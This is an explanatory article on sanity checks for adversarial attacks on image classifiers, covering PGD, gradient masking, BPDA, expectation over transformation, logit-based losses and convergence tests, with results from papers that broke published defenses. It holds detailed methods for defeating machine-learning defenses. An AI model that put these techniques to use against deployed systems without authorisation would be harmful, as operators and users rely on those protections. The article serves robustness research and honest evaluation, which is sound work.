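# Sanity checks and indicators that an adversarial attack has failed to converge

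## What the checks are for and where they came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual example is a photograph changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses. To find out whether one works, they attack the defended model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly, but a weak attack makes that count too high. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defenses, reports that later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Sanity checks are tests that an evaluator runs on the attack to learn whether it was strong enough for its failure to be evidence that the defense works.

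### Setting up an attack

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

The main limit on the attacker's capability is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker move each color value up or down by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

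A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and the workings of the defense. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or attacks a substitute model and hopes the results carry over to the real one. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal.

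The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is, goes down. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats this update:

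$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, and $B$ the set of all inputs within ε of the original. A run goes like this:

1. Choose a random starting point $x_0$ inside $B$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
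3. Keep only the signs, and move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into $B$: wherever a pixel value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, anywhere from ten to thousands of times, and see whether the model now gives a wrong label.

If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The formula uses the gradient's sign because an ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel move independently, so the steepest ascent moves every pixel by the full step. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

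PGD is a local search that uses only the slope of the loss at the current point to choose each step. On the networks that Mądry and colleagues examined, the loss climbed steadily, leveled off after a few steps, and ended at similar values from many random starts. That is decent evidence that local search was enough for those networks, but it no longer applies if a defense changes the loss surface, which may happen when the defense changes the architecture or the training.

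### Why a failed attack proves so little

If PGD finishes and the model still gives the right label, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. The output is the same in both cases. Checking every possible image is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each of which can take up to 17 levels within a budget of 8/255, giving roughly 10^3780 candidates.

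A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust on that input, because anyone can feed the adversarial example to the model and watch it fail. The inputs that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones, plus any on which the attack fell short, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real figure. A better attack can lower this bound but never raise it. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who runs several attacks count an input as robust only if it survives all of them.

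Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this in a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk of a model with weights $\theta$, meaning the average over inputs of the worst loss anywhere within the budget. Let $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ be the average loss that a particular attack $f$ achieves. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

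$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

The worst case covers every input the attack could have produced, so accuracy under attack can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, but it can be much higher. PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to clean up images before classification, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack its designers had used, but less than 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a method that needs no gradients. A denoising defense for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples made with PGD, started at 47% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed. Someone choosing between the two CIFAR-10 defenses by their published accuracy would have picked the weaker one.

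### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks most often miss existing adversarial examples because of gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. The original input is 0, the perturbation budget allows any value from −1 to 1, and the model errs wherever its loss exceeds 0.8.

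First, suppose the loss is flat at 0.1 up to the point 0.7, where it jumps to 5. Every point beyond 0.7 is an adversarial example, but PGD starting at 0 never moves, however many iterations it runs, because the slope there is exactly zero. It would succeed only if a random start happened to land beyond 0.7.

Now suppose the loss is jagged, say $L(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$. Overall, this is an upward ramp with a tiny ripple, and the adversarial examples lie at the right-hand end. But the ripple dominates the slope, which is $1 + 5\cos(100x)$. The slope is negative at about 44% of points, where PGD steps left, away from the adversarial examples. The gradient is large and mathematically correct, but it doesn't show where the loss is high.

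Both flat and jagged losses occur in real networks. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) uses a flat loss to explain defensive distillation, a training method that smooths a network's outputs around its training points. An attacker can train an undefended substitute, whose gradients are intact, and adversarial examples made on the substitute often fool the defended model too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a jagged loss in k-winners-take-all, a defense that zeroes all but the *k* largest activations in a layer. A tiny change in the input alters which activations are kept, so the prediction changes abruptly.

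Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) studied an ImageNet classifier trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Training made the loss surface curve sharply near each image, so the single-step attack produced weak perturbations. A check for vanishing gradients alone would have missed this, because the average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard model. However, the direction of the single-step attack matched the final direction of a multi-step attack less closely, with average cosine similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02.

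### The 2018 case study

The checks became widely known through *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which re-evaluated the nine defenses accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defense itself.

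Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a component is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation. The researchers had a remedy for each, including BPDA for components without usable gradients and EoT for randomness. With these they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, each within the perturbation limit its designers had set. The table gives the accuracy left after their attacks, for each defense on its own.

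| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
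| PixelDefend | Exploding or vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (partly broken) | Exploding or vanishing | MNIST digits, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

At least one defense was published with results that suggested the attack used to test it had failed. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, was combined with adversarial training and reported to keep 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, so the attack with full access to the model had done worse than one that didn't use the model at all. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of a problem with the white-box attack, replaced it with a better one, and lowered accuracy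 to 30%.

Their paper lists five such symptoms:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The paper notes that these behaviors may not characterize every case of masked gradients. It won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to a 2018 summary on the blog *The Morning Paper*. The list remained in use long afterward.

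### The 2019 checklist

A year later Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye, Mądry and Papernot, turned signs like these into a three-tier checklist for people who build or review defenses. The first tier, common severe flaws, covers mistakes that can invalidate a robustness claim altogether. To avoid them, the evaluator has to state a threat model, attack the whole defense with an attack designed for it (an adaptive attack), and run basic sanity tests. These tests check that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, that attack success rises with the perturbation budget, and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing under high distortion. The second tier, common pitfalls, holds items that matter a great deal where they apply but do not apply to every defense. These include confirming that the attack has converged and trying at least one attack that uses no gradients. The third tier,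 special-case pitfalls, includes attacking with random noise and testing any newly invented attack on a model already known to be weak.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It says that completely ineffective defenses that satisfy every item probably exist, and that some of the strongest defenses then known, such as Mądry's adversarial training, did not satisfy them all. The first item tells the reader not to follow the list mindlessly. The authors included each item because they knew of several evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw. They also expected the common flaws to change with time.

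In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues showed that the caution was justified by breaking thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, even though nearly all of them came with adaptive evaluations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) blamed such failures on neglect of the guidelines, which are hard to apply, and proposed indicators that software can compute. The checks are still in use, however. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defense does not obfuscate gradients by showing that attacks grow stronger with more iterations and that a black-box attack does worse than the white-box ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports black-box attacks, transfer attacks and sweeps of attack strength for the same purpose.

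### What kind of rule a check relies on

Each of these checks tests a relation between attack results that must hold, or nearly always holds, when the attack is strong enough. If the results violate that relation, the attack is at fault.

Suppose that out of 100 correctly classified inputs, random sampling fools the model on 12, while PGD with the same budget fools it on 8. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example on at least four inputs, and the 92% robust accuracy it implies is too high. The true figure is at most 88%, but the comparison can't show whether it is 85% or zero, so the evaluator has to repair the attack and measure again.

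How far a check can be trusted depends on why the relation it tests should hold, and some relations follow from logic alone. A budget of 8/255 allows every change that a budget of 4/255 allows, so the best possible attack cannot do worse with the larger budget, whatever the model or defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of neural networks that read ballots, reports that an automated variant of PGD violated this relation, with results that did not change consistently in one direction as the budget grew. Some of the networks, which were often maximally confident, also had gradients of exactly zero because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A modified loss function got around this problem.

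Carlini and colleagues want the success rate to rise strictly with the budget, but the fact that each larger budget includes the smaller ones means only that the rate cannot fall. A flat stretch in the curve is suspicious because of what evaluators have seen in other models, but it is not a contradiction as long as success eventually reaches 100%.

The rule that white-box attacks beat black-box attacks rests partly on logic and partly on experience. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. In practice, people usually run PGD, which isn't guaranteed to beat every method that ignores gradients. It usually does, because gradients give a lot of information about where the loss rises. The same reasoning applies to iterative and single-step attacks. An iterative attacker could always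 include the single large step among the candidates, but ordinary PGD takes smaller steps and may never visit that point.

The expectation that gradient attacks beat random search is based entirely on experience. In thousands of dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the loss climbs, so it normally achieves very little. If random search still succeeds on an input where the gradient attack failed, this proves that the gradient attack missed something, but not that gradient masking was the reason. A handful of such cases among thousands of inputs may only call for more restarts.

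Relations that rest on experience can also hold for the wrong reason. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues warned that then-current gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized models. On such a model, a gradient-free attack may do worse than PGD simply because both are failing. The classifier that Habibi and colleagues tested in 2026 is randomized, so a poor result from a black-box attack is less reassuring there than it would be on a deterministic model.

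## Before the attack: checking that the gradient carries information

A gradient attack can fail simply because its gradients are useless. These checks come first because they take a few gradient computations on a few hundred inputs, which is far less compute than a full evaluation needs.

### Counting unusable gradients

The quickest check is to run PGD for a few steps and record the largest absolute entry of each gradient. If it is zero, the whole gradient is zero and the PGD update doesn't change the input. Infinite entries and "not a number" values, which come from operations such as dividing zero by zero, also ruin the update. A gradient can also be missing because the software found no differentiable path from the loss back to the input. Some attack code replaces a missing gradient with zeros, so the evaluator should look at the gradient before the code processes it. *Indicators of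 Attack Failure* later automated this check.

The number of images with a zero gradient can be high even for a model with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, by Mahmood and colleagues, tested networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attack was 20 steps of PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the networks classified correctly. For ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. A linear classifier had no zero gradients. For a smaller convolutional network, the first gradient was zero on all 500 marked bubbles and on none of the blank ones. An overall figure of 50% would have hidden that the attack couldn't start on one of the two classes, so it helps to count zero gradients separately for each class.

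The training data for these networks contained only clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. With borderline marks added, ResNet-20's count fell to 179 out of 1,000, while the smaller network's hardly changed.

### How a confident network loses its gradient

The zeros came from the last step of the network. A classifier's final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

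$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient is tiny and can be rounded to zero. This rounding can affect even an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient and so wouldn't be affected by tiny coefficients in exact arithmetic.

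Mahmood and colleagues worked through a marked bubble for which ResNet-20 gave the logits 49.218 (marked) and −48.582 (blank):

1. The exponentials are about 2.4 × 10^21 and 8.0 × 10^−22.
2. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding the second exponential to the first changes nothing, and the probability of "marked" comes out as exactly 1.
3. The probability of "blank" should be about 3.4 × 10^−43. The smallest 32-bit number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10^−38, and the result underflows to 0.
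4. The two coefficients in the gradient are therefore 1 − 1 = 0 and 0. Backpropagation multiplies this zero by the derivatives of all the earlier layers, so the gradient at the input is zero as well.

A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. The smaller of its two probabilities was 1.3 × 10^−16, which a 32-bit float can represent, and the gradient stayed nonzero.

A gradient can also be nonzero but partly wrong, and counting zeros does not detect the error. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, the larger probability rounds to 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, while the smaller one keeps full precision up to a gap of about 87. Between those values, the gradient still contains the term that raises the wrong logit but has lost the term that lowers the correct one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) study such rounding errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors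 in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* and conclude that the gap between the two largest logits strongly affects their size.

A random starting point does not reliably fix zero gradients, because they were so common on the ballot networks that the attack could land on another one after its first step.

### Attacking the logits instead

One fix is to divide all the logits by a constant before the softmax. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so an adversarial example for the rescaled model also fools the original. In the ballot example, dividing by 10 shrinks the logit gap from 97.8 to 9.78 and raises the smaller probability to about 6 × 10^−5, which causes no numerical problems.

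Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model by running 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack work. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends the same kind of rescaling and reports many images on which an attack failed while the loss was below 10^−8. An evaluator can check the attack's log for failures at near-zero loss, which are not evidence of robustness.

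The best constant differs from input to input, so Yu and colleagues divide each input's logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a fixed number when they differentiate. The newer version of their loss then multiplies the result by a factor chosen to minimize rounding error.

The other approach is to drop the softmax and attack the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it becomes positive exactly when the model errs. Its weakness is that it grows and shrinks with the logits, and a defense with extreme logits could in principle still mask it. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits:

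$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. In their comparison on models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21% worse than DLR on individual models and at most 5% better.

A ballot-bubble classifier has only two classes, so there is no third logit. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator of the loss, which amounts to an untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss. The table gives robust accuracy with each loss under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

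| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
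| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Under an attack using cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of the convolutional network VGG-16 fell to 0% at a budget of 64/255 but was 45.3% at 255/255, a budget that lets the attacker replace any image with any other. ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks seemed to become more robust as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, although it had no robustness at all.

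The last two rows, for the network whose first gradient was zero on every image, show why we shouldn't read too much into a zero gradient. At 8/255 the working attack also fails on every image, so it agrees with the original 100%, even though the cross-entropy attack had provided no evidence for that figure. At 64/255 the original 100% was at least 50 points too high.

### Removing the defense

Most models under evaluation, unlike ballot networks, have a defense that can be removed. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing every component meant to provide robustness, keeping the rest, and running the same attack code again. The remaining parts often include extras that came with the defense, such as a layer that compensates for lost accuracy. If the stripped model still looks robust, those extras are probably breaking the attack, and the evaluator should fix the attack before returning to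 the full defense.

If the defense contains a non-differentiable component, a related test is to add only that component to an undefended model and confirm that the attack succeeds. If the defense's strength is adjustable, lowering it should also make the model vulnerable. The ballot networks would have failed this test immediately, because an undefended classifier that withstands a budget of 255/255 points to a broken attack.

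### Fixing the randomness

The stochastic gradients of a randomized defense are easy to recognize, because two gradients computed on the same input differ. Counting zeros can miss them, since a single gradient may be large and finite, but a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.

To separate the randomness from other faults, Carlini and colleagues suggest drawing one random value and using it both in the attack and when testing the result. This makes the defense deterministic, so the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, something else is wrong. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall.

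*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) applied this kind of control to purifiers that add noise to an image and then reconstruct it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. People had largely attributed the robustness of these defenses to removing the adversarial perturbation. Tests in which the attacker knew the random choices showed that the purifiers could not remove perturbations, and that their robustness had come from randomness steering attacks away from effective directions. That narrows the evaluator's problem to finding a perturbation that works across many random draws.

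Expectation over transformation (EoT) does this by maximizing the average loss over the defense's random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws $k$ transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each, and averages them. The random error in this average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so quadrupling $k$ halves it.

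A small number of draws can be enough. Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops parts of each layer, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also had to fix a second fault, since dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten, accuracy stayed below 10%.

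The random resizing and padding defense has about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues concluded that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EoT reduced accuracy to zero by sampling new combinations at every step, without having to list them all.

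### Replacing the gradient with noise

A gradient can be finite, nonzero and repeatable but still useless, as on the jagged loss described earlier. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) measured the share of nonzero gradient entries in spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent, and checked gradient norms to rule out masking. A normal norm rules out vanishing gradients, but it doesn't show that the gradient points in a useful direction. Attacks on these networks also have to use a smooth substitute for the firing rule, so sparse gradients may reflect the substitute as much as the network.

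A better test of the gradient's direction is to replace the gradient with random noise and rerun the attack. If the results don't get worse, the real gradient contributed nothing.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Keep It Real*, a study of image compression as a defense. The defended model compresses and decompresses each ImageNet image before classifying it, in the hope of discarding the perturbation. One learned compressor, Hyperprior, looked almost invulnerable. After 400 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, the classifier's accuracy was 78.92%, compared with 79.20% under no attack. With random vectors in place of the gradient through Hyperprior, it was 79.22%. At 16/255, the random vectors lowered accuracy slightly more than the real gradient did, to 76.58% rather than 77.84%.

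On a truly robust model, the real gradient and the noise would also both fail, so matching results in this control alone don't show that the gradient is uninformative. It helps to run the comparison at a budget large enough for a working attack to succeed, or to compare how much each version raises the loss. Räber and colleagues resolved this ambiguity for Hyperprior by repairing the gradient, after which the defense collapsed.

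### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Hyperprior has shattered gradients in Athalye and colleagues' broad sense of the term, which includes operations that are differentiable on paper but whose gradients don't help an attack. In other defenses, a step function causes the problem. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged. The encoding's true derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

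Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real model forward but substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome layer when it computes gradients. The simplest case is a preprocessor $g$ that returns nearly the same image it received, as a denoiser does. Since $g(x) \approx x$, its derivative should be roughly that of the identity function, and the attacker can ignore $g$ on the way back:

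$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker passes the current image through $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at $g$'s output, and uses that gradient to update the image that went into $g$. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The forward pass has to use $g$ itself. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker or failed.

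BPDA attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp. On a model without adversarial training, the attack by the encoding's own designers had reduced accuracy to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at half that budget.

Räber and colleagues tried two substitutes on their compressors: the identity function and a neural network (a U-Net) trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives the remaining accuracy at a budget of 4/255. HiFiC and CRDR are learned compressors that fill in realistic detail.

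| Compressor | No attack | Gradient through the compressor | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

BPDA broke Hyperprior but was much less effective than the ordinary gradient on HiFiC and CRDR, where the ordinary gradient was informative. BPDA fixes a particular fault and isn't a stronger attack in general, so an evaluator should run both.

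From results like these, Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstruction makes a compressor hard to attack and that gradient masking isn't the reason. The evidence partly supports this. The standard deviation of the loss around an image was 0.33 for CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, so realism doesn't seem to add masking. But it was 0.05 for the bare classifier, which suggests that both versions mask gradients to some extent. The accuracies in the table also come from attacks of only ten steps. With 400 steps on a smaller sample, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell to 19.22%, still well above the low-realism version's 7.68%.

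The identity function is also a poor substitute for a preprocessor that changes the image a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared what several purifiers do to clean images. BPDA worked well against blurring filters and JPEG, which stayed close to the identity, but was much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which made larger, structured changes.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

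Diffusion purifiers add a further difficulty because they process an image in many successive steps, and backpropagation multiplies together the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the product is about 2 × 10^−46, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the product is about 2 × 10^41, which is too large for a 32-bit number and becomes infinite. Both cases show up in the first count. With fewer steps, the gradients can pass the count but still be too small or erratic to use.

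Reparameterization avoids differentiating through a long computation by searching over a different variable. Suppose the model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a long optimization loop that cleans the image. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop does not change, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then sets $x = h(z)$ and adjusts $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't involve the loop.

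Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that its generator, a network that produces images, can make. The natural choice for $h$ is the generator. Athalye and colleagues found generated images that lay close to the originals and fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would leave these images unchanged, but the actual defense searches for the nearest image by gradient descent, which is imprecise enough to disturb them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy therefore seems to come from the imprecise search, because replacing an image with the nearest generated one gives no protection in itself.

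BPDA can also avoid backpropagating through a chain of computations. PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9% without computing a gradient through the purifier.

A simple substitute works poorly for diffusion purifiers, but an attack can compute the full gradient instead. Memory is often the obstacle because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step. *ADBM* (2024) avoided this problem with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of those results and recomputes the others when needed. It combined the full gradient with many EoT draws to re-evaluate DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, after finding earlier adaptive evaluations insufficient.

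Purifiers that run their own optimization loop can also break an attack through a software default. Each step of the loop uses a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate through a gradient computation. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, doesn't keep the information needed for this unless the programmer asks for it. Without it, the attack may treat each cleaning step as a constant and return a finite, nonzero gradient for a simpler defense than the real one, with no error message. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) found that evaluations with this kind of mistake can severely overstate robustness. Its own attacks kept the inner loop differentiable and averaged over the loop's randomness with EoT.

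## Has the optimization run to its end? Iterations, step size and restarts

Even with an informative gradient, PGD may stop while the loss is still rising, jump back and forth over an adversarial example, or get stuck at a local maximum near its starting point. An attack has converged when more iterations no longer improve its result. Testing for convergence usually takes several full attack runs, but you can catch one common mistake with simple arithmetic before running the attack.

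### Can the attack reach the limit?

Each step of an ℓ∞ attack moves a pixel value by at most the step size α, so $T$ steps move it by at most $T\alpha$. An attack that starts from the original image can use its whole budget only if

$$T\alpha \geq \varepsilon$$

Ten steps of 0.5/255 add up to 5/255. An evaluator who runs this attack with a budget of 8/255 has tested only a budget of 5/255.

With random starts, the safe requirement is stricter, $T\alpha \geq 2\varepsilon$, because a pixel that starts 8 below its original value may have to end 8 above it, a distance of 16. Ten steps of 0.5 can take a pixel to a given limit from only about 31% of uniformly random starting positions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, give the example of 12 steps of ε/6, which reach the limit from any starting point if the gradient keeps its direction.

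Passing this test shows only that the limit is within range. If the gradient changes direction along the way, some of the steps cancel out.

### Loss curves and the doubling test

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations. The curve should level off, and if it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. They also suggest plotting the loss for a single input. Under PGD, the loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help. The plotted inputs should be ones that survived the attack, because an average over all inputs can look flat while a few losses are still climbing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* turns this check into an automatic flag for incomplete optimization.

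A simpler test is to double the number of iterations and see whether the attack breaks any more inputs. If doubling changes nothing on 100 inputs, it could still change the result on up to about 3% of all inputs, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 inputs, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

The number of iterations an attack needs generally grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks as the step size grows. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, though they also cite a case that took a million. Saving compute is a poor reason to stop early, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

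An attack that stops too soon can make a defense look stronger than it is, as happened with adversarial logit pairing. This training method penalizes a network if its logits for an image differ from its logits for an attacked copy. Its inventors claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) raised the number of PGD steps in the inventors' evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Loss curves for single images showed that the attack needed more steps on the defended network than on an ordinary one, but still succeeded.

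The inventors acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased models, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap between 27.9% and 0.6%.

### Step size

The doubling test can't detect a bad step size. Suppose the model errs only if one pixel rises by between 2.5 and 3.5, and the loss peaks at 3. An attack that starts at 0 with a step size of 2 moves to 2, then alternates between 4 and 2 forever. The loss curve is flat on average, and more iterations would change nothing. With a step size of 1, the attack reaches 3 on its third step.

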